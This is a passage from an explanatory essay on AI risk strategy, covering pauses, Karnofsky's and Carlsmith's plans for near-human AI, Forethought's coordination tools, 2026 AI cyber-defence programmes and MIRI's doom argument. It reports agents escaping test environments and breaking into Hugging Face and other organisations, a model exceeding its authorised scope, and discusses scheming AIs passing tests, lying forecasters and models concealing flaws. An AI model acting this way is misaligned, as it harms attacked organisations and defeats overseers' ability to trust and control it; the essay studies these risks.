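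Bostrom also considers developers who can test the system as they go. In his model, a system that would cause a catastrophe with probability r also fails each test with probability r. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This requires leaders who will hold back after bad results and tests that a dangerous system is likely to fail. A scheming AI might recognise a test and pass it.

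### Proposals to pace the frontier

By 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were asking for more time. In July, more than 1,300 of their employees called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises his argument as being that slower gains in capability could buy a year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei also argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago.

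In the small model, with k at 0.2, one extra year raises the chance of survival from 60 to 66 percent, and two raise it to 70. If AI has already made safety research five times as fast, the chance is 81 percent with one extra year and 88 percent with two. So the case for an extra year or two depends heavily on Amodei's claim about productivity.

In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and reduces the danger from every later system. Gan takes the model's figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that an unregulated race from AI that fully automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The project thinks regulators could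 reduce that chance to about 40 percent by capping each company's risk. Gan treats the caps as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this reduction, safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger every month. Because the rate is derived from the project's estimates, it is not evidence that they are right.

A pause produces more safety knowledge if the company uses it for safety research. If the company stops all its research and gives the computing power to customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed, from what people learn by watching the systems in use. If it moves its capability research budget into safety instead, knowledge grows at more than twice the usual speed, so people learn more than four times as much in a pause of the same length. The gains diminish as more computing power goes to safety. Putting all of it into safety,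 twenty times the normal share, makes learning less than three times as fast.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to finish no more than a year late, before a rival catches up. In the example, safety knowledge has to reduce the danger from the final system by a factor of 57. This takes at least 17 of the 30 available months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

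One plan that can work is for the company to spend a year only on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety research. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. However, customers get nothing until the work is finished, after two and a half years.

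Gan places the year of learning at the start, while Bostrom prefers to pause when the most capable system is available to study. They differ because safety research is equally productive throughout Gan's main example, whereas Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists. People are less protected while they wait for that burst, and a late pause cannot undo a catastrophe or a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

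Gan's model includes the rival only as a deadline. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race itself. In that model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom if AGI arrives changes direction at a certain market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them with a net loss. A policy that slows every firm by limiting its resources therefore may not make the eventual system safer.

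Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also has to assume that what people learn from one system will still protect them from much more capable ones. If those lessons stop applying before superintelligence, a pause spent studying near-human AI will make near-human AI safer but leave most of the transition risk unchanged.

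## The argument that near-human AI can make the world lastingly safer

Delay permanently lowers total risk when people use it to learn or build something that lasts. Optimists think early trustworthy AI could build many such things, because it would supply an enormous amount of expert labour when people needed it most. Their argument has four premises.

1. Developers can make near-human AI trustworthy more easily than superintelligence.
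2. In large numbers, such AIs would greatly improve foresight, coordination and defence.
3. Those gains would be enough to stop people from building unaligned superintelligence, or to contain it if somebody did.
4. The gains would persist.

If the first premise is false, the company in the example may have nothing it can safely rely on. If only the fourth is false, its AIs still get the world through some dangerous years. A sceptic can accept this and still say the company has only bought time.

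### Trusting AI of roughly human ability

Experts can still follow most of what a near-human AI does, and an AI no cleverer than its examiners can't easily fool them. Karnofsky thinks the alignment problem might be easy to solve for such systems, or might not arise at all, but that it might also be extremely hard.

One simple method Karnofsky suggests is to train some AIs as watchdogs. A watchdog makes the best case it can that another AI is dangerous, if possible by pointing to what is happening inside that AI. People investigate a random sample of these accusations in depth, and training rewards the watchdog for important, correct ones and penalises it for spurious ones. This might work well when the watchdog and the AI it examines have similar abilities. Karnofsky expects such methods to weaken as AI advances, because human judges will find the arguments harder to follow and the AI under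 examination will get better at noticing when it is being tested.

This supports the comparison in the first premise, but the company also needs to succeed in the time it has. Making its AI trustworthy could be far easier than aligning superintelligence and still take longer than six months.

Some critics think the plan to achieve alignment with AI's help is circular. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who say it contains an "ordering error" because people have to achieve alignment before they can safely get much help from AI.

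Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a reply to this objection, because even before people have solved alignment, they can use AI that is unable to disempower them. They would use it to strengthen the three things his safety loop improves, which he calls security factors. AIs could speed up safety progress by running alignment experiments, improve risk evaluation by designing tests for dangerous abilities, and strengthen capability restraint by helping rival developers negotiate.

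The safety loop can keep ahead of the capability loop in two ways. People can learn to handle more capable AI as fast as they learn to build it, or they can become good enough at restraint to stop building until they are ready. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that while people hold AI at one level of capability, their AI assistants stop improving too, so the safety loop loses much of its feedback.

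Carlsmith himself doubts that people will benefit from a sweet spot, and especially that they will benefit for long. Suppose AI can transform safety work once it reaches level 100 on some scale, and can disempower humanity at level 140. If the best systems gain ten levels a month, the sweet spot lasts four months. Better precautions that raise the upper limit to 160 would extend it to six months, and halving the speed of progress as well would extend it to a year. But AI might not be able to transform safety work until it can also disempower humanity, in which case there is no sweet spot. People might also fail to get good safety work out of an AI that could do it, which would make even a long sweet spot of little use.

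This gives developers a reason to save their restraint for the sweet spot, when a month's pause gives them a month of work by very capable AIs. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this because early restraint may make later restraint easier by giving people practice at coordinating. He also thinks it is reasonable to distrust anyone who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

Carlsmith calls the stage beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on them to choose not to. He is right, in his reply to Leahy's objection, that unaligned AI can be useful. But the company can't stay in the sweet spot forever if AI keeps advancing, so before it leaves, it has to turn the useful AI into AI with trustworthy motives.

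### Foresight, coordination and defence

Forethought divides the most promising uses of AI into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and what they could do about it, coordination tools help them agree on a plan, and risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers.

#### A forecaster that rivals both trust

The two rival governments in Carlsmith's example would go slowly only if both believed that rushing was dangerous. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring different parties' expectations closer together.

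Both governments would have to trust such a system. Its developers could train it on records up to a certain date and test it on later events, so that the answers wouldn't be in its training data. Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote Forethought's proposal with Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested in a podcast using obscure events, such as developments in a small town, because major events are too connected to everything else. Each government could then ask thousands of its own questions and wait to see what happened. If about 70 percent of the events that the system rated 70 percent likely took place, and it did equally well on both governments' questions, neither would have much reason to think it was biased toward the other. Both would then ask how likely a hurriedly built superintelligence is to escape human control. If the answer was 50 percent and both believed it, each would know that the other also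 had a reason to wait.

The system's answer to the last question is the hardest to trust, because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, and a good record on small-town news is little evidence that the system can predict what one would do. A scheming AI could also answer thousands of ordinary questions honestly and lie about this one. The governments might ignore even an excellent forecaster, and Vaintrob says she often worries about how to get people to use such tools.

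#### An inspector that leaks nothing

Governments that agree about the danger may still not trust each other to keep a treaty. Suppose China wants to prove that one of its data centres isn't training a forbidden model, without revealing where the data centre is or what it does instead. Human inspectors would learn more than China wants to reveal.

Vaintrob describes how an AI might check whether China is complying. The United States supplies an AI inspector that it built and trusts. China gives the inspector all the information it needs about the data centre, and the inspector tells the Americans only whether China is complying. The inspector is then reset to its pre-inspection state, in a way that China can verify, so that it forgets everything else. China would also want to run it on machines with no other connection to the outside world.

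This is difficult because both countries have to trust the same machine. The United States needs to know that China hasn't tampered with it or given it false records, while China needs to know that the machine's makers haven't taught it to hide secrets in its reports. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six technologies, ordered roughly from most to least achievable now, and confidential monitoring is last. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes uses of automated negotiation, which is earlier in the list, isn't possible today.

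Automated negotiation could help the two countries reach a treaty in the first place. Human negotiators usually have time to revise a complicated proposal only a few times. AI delegates with information about what each side wants could search a huge number of versions for one that both might accept. They would be useful only if each delegate acted in the interests of the side it represented, and Forethought considers that an unsolved problem too.

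#### Screening DNA orders

The risk-targeted cluster includes automated safety research, better information security and protection against pandemics. Forethought suggests, for example, that screening could stop malicious people from making new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

Someone who wants to build a virus but has no sample of it can order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes DNA to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If one matches, an employee checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory. A customer may try to evade screening by altering the sequence without changing what it does, or by splitting the order among several companies. An AI that predicted what unfamiliar DNA would do could detect the altered sequences, and one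 with access to every company's orders could detect that the pieces fit together.

Of these three tools, screening requires the least trust in AI, because people can test it by counting how many disguised sequences it catches. But it protects them only if nearly every supplier uses it, and a virus that gets past it still has to be detected and contained by other means.

#### Changing which capability comes first

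The market will probably produce many of these tools eventually, so Forethought's case depends on small speed-ups that change the order in which protective and dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose AI lets amateurs design a pandemic virus from January, but screening good enough to catch their orders arrives in March. If a philanthropist's money brings the screening forward three months to December, the two dangerous months disappear. By April, the worlds with and without the extra money look the same, unless the pandemic has happened in one of them.

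The general strategy is called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024) defines it as speeding up technologies that increase safety while reducing the development of dangerous ones, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Forethought emphasises the speeding up. It expects to gain only weeks or months in some cases, but notes that when AI is improving rapidly, a month can greatly change what the tools can do.

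The best objection to the second premise is that the same labour can also make the world more dangerous. Carlsmith worries that AI able to automate capability research will arrive well before AI able to do the messier work of safety, and that companies will invest too little in safety even once AI can do that work. Some protective tools are themselves dangerous. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group plot a coup, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. Automated alignment research might also make it easier to automate AI research in general.

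Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept that a tool can do harm by speeding up AI development, but reply that this effect varies with the tool. Negotiation software, for instance, probably does almost nothing to advance AI. They also argue that people can speed up a protective tool without anyone's permission, but have to persuade everyone who might develop a dangerous technology in order to delay it.

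That is a good reason to work on protective tools, but people can also speed up dangerous capabilities without permission, and they usually have much more money to do it. Premise 2 is therefore plausible as a claim about what near-human AI could do, but how the AI is used will depend on what its owners tell it to work on.

### Magma and IAIA

Even if one company uses its AI wisely, others may not. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the researcher John Wentworth complained that it discusses how capable AI is and how capable it can safely be without making clear whose AI, even though humanity's survival depends on everyone's AI. Carlsmith replied that he had addressed this in an earlier essay in the series, and that he had left out some complications to keep the framework simple.

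Karnofsky's 2022 scenario deals directly with the other developers. Its two main characters are Magma, a leading AI company that expects to build world-changing AI within a year, and IAIA, an agency that tracks such projects around the world and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. IAIA might be anything from a private nonprofit to an international body backed by a treaty. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent and well-intentioned and trust each other, which he admits is rather rosy.

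At first, Magma has no powerful AI it can trust. It works on alignment, guards its models against theft and looks for mergers and other deals with its competitors that would reduce the pressure to race. IAIA learns what each project is doing and presses the careless ones to improve.

The second phase begins when Magma has AI that is both very powerful and reliably aligned, while careless developers still threaten everyone. This is the position of the company in the example. Magma now has several uses for its AIs:

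- They find and repair security holes, in Magma's products and through government programmes, so that a misaligned AI would have fewer to exploit.
- They do useful work throughout the economy. A misaligned AI trying to earn money or win allies would then have to compete with equally able AIs that behave well.
- They search for signs that misaligned AIs are active, and help to obstruct them.
- They develop better and cheaper alignment methods, which Magma gives away. IAIA can then insist that other companies' systems do at least as well in alignment tests as if those methods had been used.
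- They monitor other developers for IAIA and advise it on strategy, for example by looking for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Karnofsky's third phase begins when there is very little risk that anyone in the world will deploy misaligned AI, though he gives no figure for that risk. Reaching this phase would not amount to existential security, because people could still use aligned AI to seize power.

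*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends this scenario and estimates how it would end. One of its two authors gives Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gives it 56 percent. The more pessimistic author expects that doubling the effort that goes into reducing the risk would lower it from 75 percent to about 73. The other expects a reduction of less than a fifth of a percentage point. These are personal judgements with wide ranges, but they suggest that even a careful company with a lead is far from safe, and that simply working harder may not help it much.

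#### When defence is not enough

Karnofsky gives three reasons why Magma's uses of AI might fail. Careless developers might invest more and overtake Magma. Its alignment methods might stop working as its systems become more capable. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous AIs could cause a catastrophe even if safe AIs had several times their resources.

The last of these is the most serious objection to premise 3, because it applies even if Magma does everything right. Suppose that safe AIs have ten times the resources of dangerous ones but have to defend a thousand targets. If they divide their effort equally, each target gets a hundredth of what the attackers can concentrate on one. Greater resources help more when defenders can reuse their work. A safe AI's repair to a widely used program can protect every computer that runs it, but each city's water supply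 has to be guarded separately. Sceptics go further and argue that no number of near-human systems could contain a superintelligence.

If defence looks likely to fail, Karnofsky would have IAIA concentrate on prevention. It could ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. He doesn't rule out that, as a last resort, Magma might have to use AI it didn't fully trust. Prevention avoids having to fight a superintelligence, because near-human AIs would only have to help people find and stop the humans trying to build one. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that advanced AI currently depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain.

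Prevention brings other problems. Carlsmith worries mainly that international restraint will often concentrate power and may give authoritarian governments an advantage. An agency with enough force to stop every AI project on Earth might be able to use that force for other purposes. Some of the defences could also make enforcement harder. Carlsmith points out that certain proposals for deterring a race rely on rivals being able to sabotage one another's AI projects through cyberattacks, which better computer security would prevent.

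So near-human AI might be enough if governments act in time and attackers don't have too great an advantage. But Karnofsky's scenario only partly supports this, because Magma keeps building more capable AI to stay ahead of the careless developers. By the third phase, aligned AIs may have helped build more powerful aligned AIs over several rounds. This fits the third answer, that early AI makes the world safe by aligning its successors.

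Karnofsky has also described developments that would depend less on staying ahead. Near-human AIs might discover a cheap alignment method that works at every level of capability, so that even careless developers use it. They might help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments agree to strict controls. Or they might become so good at fixing software that people could contain even extremely capable AI. He thinks any of these is possible, and that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with capability research for long if it led to one of them.

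### Do the gains persist?

The fourth premise extends the argument from safety for a decade to permanent safety. One simple way to examine it is to imagine that frontier AI, the most capable in existence, has become much stronger since near-human AI made a particular improvement. The improvement passes the persistence test if it still protects people.

Lasting safety is a demanding test because defenses must hold against weapons that don't exist yet. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* suggests that, within a few years, AI might invent technology that would otherwise have arrived in 2050, giving the AIs or the people who control them overwhelming military force. It uses the example of a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* in which artificial bees break windows and squeeze through cracks in doors to kill the people inside. Better locks would improve home security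 but would not stop such an attack.

Once a software flaw is patched, a stronger AI can't exploit it, but that AI may find flaws that near-human AIs missed. Suppose a program has a thousand flaws and near-human AIs find and repair 900 of them. If a much stronger AI can find half of the remaining hundred, it has fifty ways in and needs only one. Defenders can stay ahead if they get to use the stronger AI first, but then their safety comes from that AI. Patching by near-human AIs would make the program lastingly safe on its own only if they could find practically every flaw that matters.

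**Formally verified software** does better. Engineers write down exactly what a program must never do, such as let one user read another's files, and then prove mathematically that it never does. The proof is still valid when the attacker is a superintelligence, so verified software passes the test as a barrier against hacking. Writing such proofs has usually taken experts too long to be practical for most software, but Carlsmith thinks that AI could radically improve the world's security if it verified enough code. However, a proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. A superintelligence would look for another way in, such as exploiting a faulty chip or persuading an employee to hand over the password.

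A treaty is unusual because it can protect people by stopping AI from advancing. If it bans AI beyond a certain level and every country obeys, near-human AI inspectors never have to face anything much cleverer than themselves. If a country secretly breaks the treaty and succeeds, those inspectors may be no match for the AI it builds. How long the treaty lasts depends on politics and on how cheap computing becomes.

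A better-informed government makes the world lastingly safer only if it uses what it knows to do something that endures, such as signing a treaty or paying for verified software. The knowledge itself goes out of date, and ministers who learned to take AI seriously may lose the next election. A government's AI advisers could improve along with frontier AI, so in principle its understanding might keep pace, but it would have to trust each new generation of advisers, including ones it could no longer check.

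Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar doubt about the tools themselves. They say it is generally hard to give an application a strong and lasting boost, because the market may catch up or the next generation of AI may make the work irrelevant. They answer that a brief advantage may come at a crucial time. Most of the tools can therefore be temporary, as long as their results last. For example, a negotiating tool that arrives a month early may be obsolete by summer, but a treaty that two governments signed with its help in the spring can still be in force.

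Karnofsky also suggests that an early advantage could reinforce itself. If aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones, people can use them to secure stronger standards and better monitoring, which keep misaligned AIs rare. He concedes that a small number of misaligned AIs might still cause a catastrophe. The advantage also lasts only if the aligned side keeps up as AI becomes stronger, which requires either aligning its successors or preventing stronger AI altogether.

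The people who make the hopeful case generally claim less than its fourth premise. Forethought's 2025 proposal has "existential security" in its title, but argues that AI tools will help humanity navigate the risks. Forethought's introduction to its later designs says that people would be much better able to notice and deal with problems, but that the challenges "might still prove insurmountable". In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar discuss making civilization's decisions "less bad". Carlsmith outlines how to use the sweet spot and hopes that things will be "a lot better after that". He also argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

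Karnofsky goes further. In his third phase, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, but he doesn't argue that this would last. Shulman predicts protection that could last for billions of years, but that protection relies on technology that near-human AI would first have to help people invent.

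## What AI-assisted cyber defence showed in 2026

Forethought's case for protective AI depends on which capabilities come first, and in 2026 two AI companies tried to control that order in computer security. When a company built a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it would keep the model from the public and let the people who maintain important software use it first, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had an equally good model. OpenAI calls the time available for these repairs the Defender's Window, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

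Holding the model back gives people time to make the repairs. Computer security is the closest thing so far to a real test of this approach, because attackers and defenders need the same skill. An AI that can find a hole in a web browser is equally useful for fixing the hole and for breaking in through it.

### Who had the models

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public but gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let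 an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also restricts its strongest models to people it has verified. By November, thousands of security professionals were taking part, and OpenAI had promised $1 billion in subsidised access. The checks are not always strict. Max Justicz, a start-up founder who follows security as a hobby, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that he joined one tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. In two hours, an OpenAI model found him a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system.

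Justicz reported the flaw and the software's maintainers fixed it, but a criminal could have passed the same identity check with a driving licence and kept the flaw secret. Stricter checks can also hinder defenders. Some researchers complained to Fernholz that limits on how defenders can use the models put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from freely available models.

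### Many flaws found, far fewer repaired

By October, Anthropic's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning had found 5,500 more, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts just over 9,300 patches released, about one for every fourteen flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

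Outsiders can best check the figures for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running list of its findings in such software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on that list by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

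VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, calls these numbers damning. The numbers make Anthropic look a little worse than it should, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has yet reported to a maintainer, and the list misses some repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the list shows as fixed. That is still only 63 a month, and at that rate getting through the 5,500 flaws from Anthropic's own scanning would take more than seven years.

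The delay comes mainly from people. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or a security firm reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then design and test a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic said in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The security expert Bruce Schneier found this strange, and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

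If nobody checks the findings before reporting them, the software's maintainers have to. Reviewers had examined 1,752 apparently serious findings by May, and 91 percent were real flaws. But when Anthropic began offering a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, the developers of the data-transfer program curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

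Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. Anthropic says businesses used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reports that in the few months after its security tool launched in March, human reviewers marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed.

AI can also write the patches. In November, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had examined the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two accounts of the results. In one, the effort prepared patches for 948 potential issues. In the other, the model built working attacks for 948 flaws, which the code's owners then patched. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per item. If the second account is right,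 cost is unlikely to stop people from repairing the most important programs.

### How long the window stays open

Defenders lose their advantage when attackers get a model as good as theirs. One way to estimate when this will happen is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, lag behind the best closed models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

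If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against using its results to predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model, after AISI's July comparison. The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software. Attackers may therefore have to wait somewhat longer for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview than AISI's figures suggest, though theft of the model could end that wait at once.

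A patch that takes two weeks to write fits into a four-month window, but some repairs take much longer. On 11 August, a researcher working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a way for attackers to take over servers that use PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The repair required major changes to PHP's engine, and its maintainers released it 71 days later, on 21 October. Defenders who need 71 days for a repair have to find the flaw in the first seven weeks of a four-month window, or in about the first twenty weeks of a seven-month window.

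A secret flaw may not stay secret for that long. OpenAI's researchers found the same PHP flaw on the same day, and the security firm Wiz later found both flaws fixed in the October release. Leaks forced the maintainers to publish a day early. Wiz and OpenAI were trying to help, but attackers with similar tools could have made the same discovery in August.

Publishing a fix also starts a race between the people installing it and attackers who learn about the flaw from the announcement. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes, and eventually millions. Cloudflare had put its own protections in place only nine hours before the announcement, and the British government took 32 services offline while it applied the updates. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, knew of no successful attack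 in the first few days, but Amazon's security team said attackers were already exploiting the flaws widely.

Some systems run software that is too old for official fixes, such as PHP 8.1 and earlier, so their owners have to upgrade or remain exposed. Many businesses avoid upgrading because it may break programs that depend on the old version. IBM and Red Hat offer to rewrite fixes for the older software versions their customers still run, and Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws this way. Non-customers have to wait for a public release and may then have to upgrade to use it. AI might make such rewriting cheap enough for everyone, but someone still has to know that an old machine exists and install the fix.

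### Patches and lasting repairs

The persistence test is whether an improvement still protects people once AI is much stronger, and the Firefox web browser provides a small trial of it. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 more. Some of those may be in code Mozilla added since, but each new model can probably find flaws that earlier ones missed.

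The PHP flaws show how a harmless mistake can become dangerous. Developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but considered it too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that an attacker couldn't have used it, "at least, not a human one". Anyone who leaves a known weakness in place because no existing attacker can use it is betting that future attackers won't be able to either.

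Removing whole classes of mistakes is a more lasting approach. Both PHP flaws arise because the engine can use memory that contains unfinished data or that it has already released. A memory-safe language prevents most such errors, either because the compiler rejects code that might cause them or because the program stops before they do harm. Rewriting a program in such a language removes the old memory errors, so even a cleverer attacker can't find them. The attacker can still exploit other mistakes, such as a rule that gives the wrong person access to a file.

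The lowest layers of software also have to be rewritten. Programmers who write websites in PHP don't manage memory, but in October a flaw in the PHP engine could expose a website even if the site's own code had no flaws. Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the uses of Mythos Preview, but gives no figures for how many programs its partners have rebuilt or what this cost. Its count of flaws is therefore a much better measure of the temporary part of the work than of the part that could last.

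The mathematical proofs behind formally verified software have been even more expensive. In the best-known case, Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, in 2009. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, a program of ten million lines would need about 23,000 person-years, which no software company would pay for.

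If the company with a six-month lead ran ten thousand copies of an AI as good as those experts and thirty times as fast, they could do 23,000 person-years of work in about four weeks. This estimate is probably optimistic, because large programs are harder to verify per line, and people would have to agree on what the programs must never do. But a computer can check the finished proofs, so the company wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote them. Verification would probably have more lasting results than any other way of using the lead to improve computer security.

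Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expresses hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The results so far show that AI can find software flaws on an enormous scale and that people can repair some of them in time. They don't yet show a permanent advantage, which would require rewriting and verifying software on a similar scale.

### Useful models that were not trustworthy

The models behind these programmes were not early trustworthy AI. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

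The problem persisted in better models. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models offline after agents tried to escape from their test environments.

Trustworthy AI has to refrain from serious harm when it has the opportunity, and these systems broke into other people's computers when they had one. This doesn't prove that the models were scheming. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's decision to shelve a valuable product is more encouraging because it shows that a company can act on a bad test result, though it isn't evidence that the product itself was trustworthy.

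OpenAI says it has made GPT-6 Cyber better at staying within limits on what it may attack. The model's training included a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, so good behaviour in similar tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Models from the GPT-5.6 family took part in the summer's intrusions, and one of them helped to find the PHP flaw. This supports Carlsmith's view that people can get valuable safety work from AI before they have solved alignment. It worked because maintainers could reproduce each reported flaw and test each patch, but they had no similar way to check for flaws a model left out. If an AI reports 948 flaws in a program and deliberately conceals one more, the program will still be open to attack even if every flaw it reported is real.

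### Why other defences are slower

Software is close to the best case for this strategy, because one repair can protect millions of machines. Even so, the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem for two years without fixing it. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), the foundation blamed a lack of resources and a structural failure in how its security team makes decisions. An AI can propose a repair in an afternoon, but an organisation may take months to accept it if its members disagree.

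Human weaknesses are also harder to fix than software flaws. Criminals took over the email account of a customer of one Glasswing bank and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the payment. No software patch can prevent employees from believing a convincing caller, so the bank has to train each new employee to be suspicious.

Biological defences take longer still. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time. AISI's figures for cyber attacks might suggest that an AI able to design such a virus would become freely available four to seven months after the first closed model with that ability. If so, a vaccine developed as fast as the Covid-19 vaccines would arrive too late.

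## The argument that near-human AI can only postpone the problem

Suppose the company with the six-month lead does everything right. Its AIs repair the world's most important software, help two rival governments agree on a treaty and speed up alignment research. Sceptics grant that this would be useful but say it would only buy time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) introduce MIRI's view to newcomers in *The Problem*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced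 "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

The argument has four premises.

1. Superintelligence will remain possible to build, and building it will keep getting cheaper.
2. A single unaligned superintelligence is enough to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop everyone else from building superintelligence for good.
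4. Alignment methods that work on AI of roughly human ability may not work on AI far above it.

Sceptics conclude that someone must still align a superintelligence. This follows from the first three premises alone, because if nobody can stop the builders forever and one failure is fatal, people can survive only if the superintelligence that gets built is aligned. The fourth premise is about how much the company's earlier success would help. If it is false, the company's methods may still work when superintelligence arrives, and the delay will have helped solve the problem.

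Yudkowsky fears that people will have to align a powerful AI on the "first critical try", because an unaligned system could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the mistake. If people could try again after every failure, he expects they could work out in a hundred years which ideas succeed. He doesn't ask for perfect alignment, and would accept a powerful AI that did the necessary job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

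### More builders, and one is enough

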